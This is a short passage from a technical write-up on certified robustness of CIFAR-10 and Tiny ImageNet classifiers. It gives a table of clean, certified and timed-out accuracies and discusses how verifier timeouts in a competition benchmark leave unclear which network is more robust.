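| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

For comparison, Dvijotham and colleagues certified 26.67% of CIFAR-10 images in 2018 at ε = 0.03, which is slightly less than 8/255. Certified accuracy at this distance has improved by only about nine percentage points in eight years, and the network still misclassifies over 40% of the unchanged images.

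Kaulen built a competition benchmark from these networks by choosing ten images for each, including three on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. He argues that verification time is becoming a major obstacle to better certified training. For example, of the two networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the wide one has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if all the images that timed out were robust, its true figure would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard one. We can't tell which network is more robust until the verifier settles more of those images.
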